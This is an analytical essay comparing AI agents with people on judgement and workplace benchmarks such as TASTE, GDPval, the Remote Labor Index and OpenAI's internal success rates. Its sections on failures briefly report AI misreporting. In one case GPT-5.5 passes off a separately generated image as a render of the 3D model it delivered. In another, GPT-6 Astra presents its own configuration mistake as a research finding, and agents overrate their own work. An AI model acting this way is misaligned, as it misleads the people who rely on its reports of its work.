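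Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone, then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, since one would otherwise have been in 40 of the 166 pairs.

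This left 92 pairs, and a model's task was to pick the proposal the researcher had preferred. The researchers spent about 90 hours on reading and discussion, or roughly an hour per usable pair. At that rate, a million marked comparisons, a modest number in reinforcement learning, would take 500 years of full-time work.

To get a human score, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference between proposals with the scores of other researchers who had not discussed those proposals with that researcher. The scores agreed with the preference 77% of the time. Of the 19 models, the best, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

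#### How firm the 60% is

The standard error of a 60% score on 92 pairs is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or about 5 points, so Fable 5 scored about two standard errors above a coin toss. That would be fairly good evidence if the researchers had tested only one model. But they tested 19, and if all 19 had been guessing independently, each would have had just under a 3% chance of reaching 60%, and there would have been about a 40% chance that at least one did. The 92 pairs also share only 50 proposals, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

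However, Fable 5 did better when it reasoned for longer. Its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version in which it saw one proposal at a time. No other model improved with effort in both versions. This suggests that Fable 5 had some real ability, but both versions used the same pairs, so a lucky set would have raised both scores.

The evidence that Fable 5 trails the researchers is stronger than the evidence that it beats chance. The 77% comes from 85 pairs and has a standard error between 4 and 5 points, so the 17-point difference is about two and a half times its standard error. If all the researchers were equally good, the agreement formula would imply that each picked the better proposal about 87% of the time and Fable 5 about 64%. These figures assume that one proposal in each pair really was better and that the researchers made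 independent mistakes. The researchers came from two organisations in the same field, so they probably share some opinions, which would make them look more accurate than they are.

Models released after Fable 5 did no better. Every other model that Baig and colleagues tested, including the newer Claude Opus 5, scored within two standard errors of a coin toss, even the lowest at about 41%. Guessing produces scores a few points below 50% about as often as scores a few points above. If a model scored far below chance on many pairs, its answers would be informative, because anyone could reverse them and do well.

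#### What misled the models

Some models changed their stated probability by up to 25 points when Baig and colleagues showed the same two proposals in the opposite order. The models most affected by the order tended to score worst.

Models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal. Both researchers and models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, it drove 42% of the models' explanations. Removing the question from the text raised scores on those pairs by 17 points, but that is only about three more correct answers because there were 18 such pairs. With the conference, an agent might similarly choose the panel that best matches the wording of the committee's request when a different one would interest the audience more.

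Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models and not others. Models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, which is a poor substitute for judging whether a proposal is good.

One reader objected, in a comment on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE*, that neither side had tried very hard. The reader noted that Fable 5 produced little text and could not search the web, and calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. That matches the reported 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for 15 proposals. A funder allocating four months of somebody's work would normally take longer, so the test is better evidence about first impressions than about considered judgement.

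### Designing tests and rating arguments

METR's November update included two kinds of task that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability for METR's staff to rate. A test may let an agent cheat or reward the wrong thing, and such flaws often become clear only after people and agents have tried it. METR's staff had this problem with their own tasks, and had to remove or change dozens of them in January.

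Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful but rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 as borderline. The most likely explanation seems to be that a design can be competent without being one METR would use. If so, the models' progress over the past year has produced better drafts but no finished test. Ratings like these would mean more if the staff also rated designs by people, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

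In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so graders must compare the scores with other people's opinions. A model then loses points for an original and correct view just as it does for a mistake. This also affects the comparison with people, because people who share a philosophical education tend to agree whether or not they are right.

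Matt Putz, one of the contributors to the METR update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. With automatic scoring, METR can run a model a thousand times and measure a change of a few points. When its staff have to read each result, they can rate only a small number, and their standards may shift from year to year.

### When every choice returns a result

Choosing experiments also takes judgement, and the models do it better than human researchers. In Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best researcher on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a lead of 2.3 times represents less than four months of progress. Models therefore probably overtook the best of these researchers around the middle of 2026.

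The most important difference from TASTE is that the model got feedback. It proposed an experiment, a coding agent ran it, and the model could use the result to choose the next one. A poor choice used some computing time but often ruled something out. In TASTE the model gave one answer and got no feedback, so it could not correct a wrong first impression.

The two tests also involve different choices. *TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste (choosing a good project) from tactical taste (choosing how to carry it out). Jaffe and Sherburn set the eight tasks themselves, so their participants mainly needed tactical taste. The researchers in TASTE judged whether a project was worth starting.

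TasteVal measured results, so a model could beat every expert. TASTE treated the researchers' preferences as the correct answers, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would have lost marks whenever it disagreed with them.

Evidence from inside OpenAI is less favourable to the models than TasteVal. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the company's agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A researcher at a company seldom receives a fixed goal with a score attached. She has to decide what would count as a good result before she can plan an experiment, whereas TasteVal's participants started with that already decided.

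The OpenAI figures suggest that models don't always do best on the tasks that are easiest to check. Between August and October the agents succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, even though a program can test infrastructure far more easily than a written update. One possible reason for the gap is that readers accept a mediocre update, while software that crashes is useless. If so, the agents succeeded more often at communication partly because the standard was lower.

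The organiser can sometimes get feedback on a choice by running a small trial. To find out which of two descriptions of the opening panel will attract more people, she can send each to 100 past guests and count the replies. An agent is well suited to this, because it can write ten versions and analyse the replies in minutes. But the trial doesn't show whether people will enjoy the panel itself.

### Whether people really judge better

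People did better than models in TASTE and at rating philosophical arguments, and METR's staff were not impressed by the models' test designs. It would be easy to conclude that judgement is a human strength. The researchers' disagreements in TASTE make this less convincing. The following figures show how often one researcher's preference matched that of researchers outside the discussion, before Baig and colleagues selected the clearest pairs:

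| Confidence of the first researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance, and discussion did not increase their agreement. Agreement was clearly above chance only among strongly confident judgements made after a discussion, which made up 65 of 353 comparisons. The 77% in the final test comes from cases in which someone had a strong opinion and saw a large difference. On most of the other pairs, the researchers predicted one another's preferences about as poorly as most models did on the clear pairs.

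Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading and more time would remove many of these disagreements. But 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would still work on other models, and 21% came from researchers giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. A later experiment might settle a disagreement about expectations, but one about priorities may never be settled, because two people can agree on every fact and still want different things from research. In those cases neither proposal is simply better, and a model's score measures how well it guesses somebody's priorities.

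All the people in TASTE and TasteVal were specialists, so neither compares models with the typical educated person. A history graduate would probably score close to chance on TASTE, because she wouldn't know the earlier work or what to expect from the techniques. The best models may well score higher than she would, though not by much. Researchers don't seem to have compared ordinary graduates with models on TASTE or any similar set of choices. The closest evidence is the simulated football club, where the consequences of a decision took seasons to appear and the beginners did worse than most of the models.

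Research proposals may also be the wrong subject for this comparison, because a typical graduate knows little about AI safety. She has sat through many dull talks, however, so she may be better placed to predict what an ordinary conference audience will like. A model has read far more conference reviews than she has, but it has never attended a talk. It is unclear which advantage matters more, but this would be fairly easy to test. Many conferences ask guests to rate each session. Researchers could take 400 pairs of past sessions, show the descriptions to graduates, professional organisers and models, and ask which session in each pair the guests preferred. The standard error would be 2.5 percentage points, and at a minute per pair each person would need less than seven hours.

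In the meantime, the committee can use what Baig and colleagues learned about collecting opinions. Each member should first score both panels alone and write down how sure they are, then discuss the panels with the others and score again. If someone still feels strongly after the discussion, that opinion is worth following. Otherwise, the scores probably mean very little, and the committee can book the cheaper panel.

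## Commissioned projects and everyday work in organisations

Choosing a panel is a single decision, but most of what a committee needs is finished work, which takes planning, memory, checking and judgement together. A budget report is easy to hand over, because the treasurer can attach three spreadsheets and write a page about what it should contain. An animated advertisement for the conference is harder, because it has to look and sound right. An email from the chair asking "can you sort out the hotel problem?" is the hardest, because only somebody who has followed the correspondence knows what the problem is.

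Researchers have tested agents on tasks resembling commissioned projects and everyday work in organisations. In autumn 2025, agents nearly matched professionals on one test but failed 39 out of 40 projects on another.

### A clear brief and an expert's answer

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks like the budget report from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one example, given in Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the model has to act as a police firearms coordinator and write the chief a formal report on buying new rifles. Other tasks involve producing legal briefs, sales forecasts or slides.

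An experienced professional also produces an answer to each task. Expert graders then compare the two answers without knowing which is the model's, and judge which is better or whether they are equally good. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to the professionals in nearly all sectors, and the win rate of OpenAI's own models had risen from about 10% to 35% in a year. In December 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reported OpenAI's figure for its next model, GPT-5.2, which beat or tied the professionals 70.9% of the time.

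A rate that includes ties needs some care, because two equally good professionals would score more than 50% against each other. If a share t of all comparisons are ties and the rest split evenly, each professional beats or ties the other at a rate of

t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

If 20% of the comparisons are ties, parity is 60%. GPT-5.2's 70.9% would be parity only if about 42% were ties. Graders who compare two long documents can usually find a reason to prefer one, so GPT-5.2 was probably ahead of the professionals on these tasks a year ago.

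Models have improved a good deal since then. OpenAI now uses an internal follow-up, GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. That comparison doesn't show how far either model is ahead of a professional, but the older result is already the best argument that models match domain experts. A typical graduate would do worse than the professionals on most of these tasks, and very probably worse than the models too.

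The case is limited because GDPval supplies a page of instructions that somebody in an office would have to write. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when the task included more context. According to Transformer, models also seemed weaker in occupations where people build connections slowly and have to work out what a client really wants.

Preferences between documents also give little information about rare, serious errors. A committee might prefer the agent's budget report nine times out of ten but regret using the tenth because it lists a sponsor that doesn't exist. Some newer tests penalise such errors more heavily. IBTimes UK describes a legal test in which any material factual error, such as citing a case that doesn't exist, reduces the score on the main measure to zero.

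### Projects that freelancers had already sold

The Remote Labor Index includes a project much like the conference advertisement, in which the client supplied a voiceover and wanted a 60-second animated film for a tree-care company. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI developed this test together, and Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, its 240 projects come from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single jobs. They include architecture, 3D design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

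Trained reviewers compare the agent's files with the ones the freelancer delivered. The agent passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. Three reviewers vote on each project, and they agree 94.4% of the time. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at release, October 2025) | 2.5% |
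| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The figures up to Fable 5 come from Scale Labs and the later ones from Anthropic. Fable 5.2's rate corresponds to 99 of 240 projects and has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so its lead over the other models is far too large to be due to chance.

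Better models produced only part of the rise. In 2025, agents could spend $30 on each project. By the middle of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the testers allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave each agent up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. They also added a critic, a separate agent that opens the files, checks them against the brief as a demanding client would, and sends the work back until it passes or the money runs out. The testers found that agents working without a critic overrated their own work.

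Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per attempt and passed 15.8% of the time, so each project that passed could have cost up to about $950, more than the average freelancer's fee. The actual cost was lower because many projects didn't use the whole budget. But someone would also have had to review six or seven finished projects to find one that passed.

#### What went wrong

Most of the failures in 2025 were obvious. The work looked amateurish in 46% of failed projects and was incomplete in 36%, with a video cut short or a file missing. Some had corrupt files, or a house whose design changed from one view to the next. A project could fail for several reasons. The newer failures are harder to see. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but its prongs were too crude for any jeweller to have sent out.

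A client paid for a picture of a redesigned bathroom made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture separately with an image generator. The 3D model it supplied was an untextured, misshapen block, which only someone who opened the file would have noticed.

An automated grader missed such flaws often enough to inflate its scores. The Center for AI Safety built the grader from a leading model and set its threshold so that it agreed with human reviewers on earlier agents. Among newer agents, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human reviewers passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A grader has to open the files in professional software and navigate them, which is the skill the agents themselves lack.

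#### A second freelancer

A second freelancer wouldn't always do at least as well as the first, so the human level on this test is below an automation rate of 100%. If the two were equally good, the second would pass (1 + t)/2 of the comparisons, where t is the share that end in ties. That is at least 50%, and would be 75% if half of the comparisons ended in ties. Fable 5.2's automation rate of 41.3% is below this whole range.

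The test's designers started with 550 projects and kept the complete, reproducible and professionally executed ones, which made the human work harder to match. An average freelancer would probably do somewhat worse than the people whose work was kept, and might not reach 50% either. Without a trial in which other freelancers attempt the same projects, it is hard to say whether the best model is far behind the ordinary professional or quite close. Comparing the best model with an ordinary graduate is easier, because somebody who has never used animation or 3D software would pass very few of these projects, even with several times as many hours as the freelancer took.

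### An exam made from experts' past work

Freelance projects leave out much of the economy, and people have to grade every one by hand. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to cover more fields and score the work with programs. More than 250 industry experts contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The exam has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from finance to manufacturing. Sun and colleagues published 150 of the tasks and withheld the rest so that developers couldn't train on them.

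Each task had to be a whole piece of work. Applying a colour filter to a video was too small to qualify, but moving a running cheetah from one video into another was suitable, because the worker has to track the animal, cut it out frame by frame, place it in the new scene and match the colours. An open request to design a game was unsuitable because no program could have checked whether the game was right.

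Scoring usually has two stages. Work that fails a basic test in the first stage scores zero. For instructions that steer a cutting machine, the test might be that the tool never collides with the part. If the work passes, the scoring program measures how accurate the part would be. An agent gets a full pass only if everything is right.

In June 2026 the best combination was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex:

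| Group of tasks | Full passes | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest (67 tasks) | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| One or more from every field (55 tasks) | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Hardest (38 tasks) | 0% | 11.2% |
| All tasks | 24.0% | |

A few other combinations passed one of the 38 hardest tasks. Since then the best pass rate has roughly doubled to 47.5%, set by GPT-6.2 Astra, with Fable 5.2 close behind. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 5.5 points on partial credit, at about 5% of Fable 5.2's cost per task. That comparison is a little uneven, because Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable 5.2's covers only 113, after the leaderboard dropped nine tasks on which a different model had run in place of Fable.

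Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of one agent, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agent didn't know how professionals would do the job. Without that knowledge, agents tended to write a quick script where a professional would have used specialist software. Graphical software was the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but agents seldom used it. OSWorld 2.0 had found a similar habit in office programs.

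A second expert might also fail some of these tasks, because the answer key is one expert's finished work. Reviewers tried to set fair tolerances, but another expert could make different and equally sensible choices. The exam therefore measures how often agents reproduce what a particular professional delivered, and there is no human pass rate to compare with the 47.5%.

### Why the scores were so far apart

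The same generation of models came close to the professionals on GDPval but passed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index. Project size doesn't explain the gap very well. Sun and colleagues put both tests in the same class, with tasks that take people hours to days. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the freelance projects stayed level or rose slightly with the freelancer's hours, so a METR-style time horizon can't be calculated for this work. The models still couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours.

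The kind of file explains more. A legal brief, a forecast and a set of slides are mostly text and numbers, which models handle well. A 3D model or a film has to look and sound right, and the worker usually has to make it in software designed to be used with a mouse. The few freelance projects that agents passed in 2025 included report writing and data retrieval, which resemble GDPval's tasks, along with sound effects, logos and advertising images, which the agents could make with specialised generators.

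GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have nearly the same formal pass mark, which is work at least as good as a professional's, but the Remote Labor Index is stricter in practice. A GDPval grader compares two readable documents and picks the better one. On the Remote Labor Index, an otherwise good film fails if its soundtrack is missing, because no client would accept it. The exam built from experts' past work is stricter still for a full pass, since a single failed check rules it out.

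The committee could therefore expect a current agent to write the budget report about as well as a professional. The committee would have to check the advertisement closely, because the best model would get it right perhaps two times in five.

### A research organisation tests its own office

Employees, unlike freelancers working from a stranger's written brief, are expected to know how their organisation likes things done. Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work. In an early attempt, *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher gave the best agents of the time tasks he had picked from his own job, and the agents failed every task.

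Hong and colleagues turned this into a regular test with five categories of work. The rubrics list the points on which Epoch would judge the same work from an employee, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of those points. Hong and colleagues call this result a failure because they would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it.

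The missing points were often the difficult ones. Models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models under test so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful student might also set the limit too low, but most would have wondered why a fifth of the results were blank.

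In a design task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart crammed with information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Models generally did better at coding and data analysis than at work that involved judgement or picking up a pattern from examples, which is consistent with METR's findings on its judgement tasks.

Fable 5.1 did pass one task, making a basic chart. It usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the average score could stay near 65% for years while models take over more and more of the office's work. In the November round, Hong again found no model that met the standard for employees.

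A standard of 100% is harsh for any first draft, since employees' work also comes back with corrections. Unreviewed work by a model is fairly compared with unreviewed work by a colleague. An untrained graduate would probably score well below 65% on the coding tasks, but might do better than the models at making a chart, where much of the skill is knowing what to leave out.

### Everyday requests inside OpenAI

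Epoch chose its tasks and wrote down what a good answer would contain. An AI company can look back at how agents did on the thousands of requests its researchers sent them, which nobody designed as tests. OpenAI's published success rates come from such records, including October's 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The success rate was 79% for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same data, also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train.

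#### How a success rate comes out of a log

In its September report, OpenAI explains that an AI agent acting as a classifier reads the session records, estimates how long a person would have needed for each task, and looks for evidence of how the task turned out. The company did not time people on each request. If a researcher asked for a repair to a broken program, for example, the evidence might be that the program ran afterwards. The report's charts leave out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, and any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

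Every part of this method can introduce errors. A crash is easy to detect, but an analysis with a hidden mistake may be counted as a success or excluded as uncertain. An AI grader can be too generous to another AI's work, as the Center for AI Safety's was, although code provides firmer evidence than a bathroom design does. The human times are also estimates, made without anyone attempting the tasks. The September figures counted a task as successful even if a person intervened, which happened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A supervised agent therefore achieves more than the unaided rates suggest.

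#### When a 46% chance is worth taking

A researcher who delegates a task spends some time c on writing the request and checking the result. If the agent fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, she does the work herself in time T. Delegating saves time on average when

c + (1 − p)T < T, or c < pT

For a three-hour task at a 46% success rate, she can spend up to 83 minutes writing the request and checking the result before delegating stops saving time. At March's 23% the limit was 41 minutes, and at 79%, the rate for monitoring, it would be more than two hours and twenty minutes. This assumes that she recognises every failure and that a failed attempt is worth nothing to her. Delegating is less attractive if she misses mistakes and more attractive if she can repair a half-finished program. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that are hard to see, so checking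 may also take longer than people expect.

OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents worthwhile. In October the median researcher's use of agents would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. When asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, researchers gave a median answer of 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These questions were hypothetical, but some habits have also changed. Several teams saw fewer colleagues come to their office hours for technical problems this year, and one team stopped holding them.

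The agents contributed less to the ideas. According to the Russian account, researchers who worked on post-training and safety for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra credited people with all the main ideas, though models helped carry them out. Specialists in pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large collections of text, said they had developed some solutions together with Codex. One of them still felt better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

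When Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon, it published a chart much like OpenAI's but covering only one period. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts its 80% mark at tasks of around nine minutes.

### Minutes or hours

Naam's case that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do starts from a figure of nine minutes. He puts the matching figure for OpenAI at 16 minutes. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, an 80% horizon of four hours. For newer models, Naam's ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google rest on projections from a general index of AI ability. Each doubling of the 80% horizon has come with a rise of about five points on that index. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had predicted.

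The projection seems reasonable. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is nearly nine hours, and METR's November figure of 27 hours at 50% success would correspond to almost seven hours at 80% if success falls with length as steeply as in the simplest version of METR's formula (β = 1). By METR's scale, OpenAI's agents ought to manage tasks 25 to 33 times longer than those in the companies' own figures, and the difference needs explaining.

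#### Insiders work faster

Part of the difference arises because METR timed newcomers, while a company's own researchers already know the code. Naam cites an estimate that insiders are up to ten times faster, which would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. If they were only three times faster, an elevenfold gap would remain.

#### Some requests can't succeed

The chair's email about the hotel might fail because it is too vague, or because the hotel has no rooms left. Real requests include some that no worker could fulfil, and a benchmark's designers remove those. Their effect depends very much on the success rate in question. Suppose a share u of requests is impossible and success on the rest follows METR's formula with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of h. The length at which overall success equals s is

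t = h × ((1 − u)/s − 1)

For an agent with a horizon of 16 hours on possible tasks, this gives:

| Share of impossible requests | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 5% | 14.4 hours | 3 hours |
| 10% | 12.8 hours | 2 hours |
| 15% | 11.2 hours | 1 hour |
| 20% | 9.6 hours | 0 |

If one request in five is impossible, an agent can't exceed 80% on tasks of any length, however able it is. A classifier that wrongly marks some successes as failures has the same effect. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools, and he reports that his conclusions hardly change when he varies the allowance. Judging by the table, though, the 80% figure seems an unreliable basis for comparing a clean test with messy office work, because an error of five points in the allowance can halve it.

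The 50% horizon is steadier, and OpenAI's published numbers allow a rough estimate of it. If 2.8 hours represents the two-to-four-hour tasks and 5.7 hours the longer ones, METR's curve fits both of October's rates with β = 0.66 and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. That is somewhat less than the three hours that the 46% alone suggested with β = 1, but the insiders' speed could still explain most of the gap to METR's 27 hours. The same curve reaches 80% at about 16 minutes. The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because his includes an upward adjustment, but both figures put the 80% horizon well under an hour.

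Repeating the exercise for March, when the two rates were 23% and 13%, gives a different picture of progress at each mark:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the length doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's latest 3.6 months but within the range of recent estimates. At 80%, it barely changed, as Naam argues. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so they are less reliable than the 50% figures. The curves suggest that agents have become much better at long requests, while a persistent share of short ones still fails. Some of those failures may be due to the agent and others to the request.

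#### Staff choose what to hand over

OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. If they mostly delegate tasks that agents do well, the success rates are higher than they would be across all of a researcher's work, and the gap between the benchmark and the job is even wider than Naam thinks. OpenAI warns that the mix of delegated tasks may have changed as the models improved, which matters more for the trend.

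In a hypothetical example, three-hour tasks are either routine or difficult. In spring, an agent succeeds at 80% of the routine tasks and 20% of the difficult ones, and researchers send it four routine tasks for every difficult one, so its overall success rate is 68%. By autumn, it succeeds at 90% and 40%, but researchers trust it more and seven in ten of their requests are difficult. Its overall rate has fallen to 55%, although it is better at both kinds of task. OpenAI's real rates rose, but they would presumably have risen faster if everyone had kept sending the same requests. This might account for some of the slow progress at 80%, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Rerunning a fixed sample of old requests with each new model would remove the problem.

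Naam's argument therefore holds up well as a warning about reliability. A researcher who wants an agent to be right four times out of five without supervision has to keep her requests very short, although the benchmark would have led her to expect that it could handle tasks lasting hours. The argument is weaker as a claim about ability. Most of the gap at 50% could come from the insider's head start, and no company has published how often a human colleague would complete the same requests. A colleague who got the chair's email would probably write back to ask which hotel problem she meant. If a classifier counts that question as an intervention, it penalises the agent for doing what a sensible employee would do.
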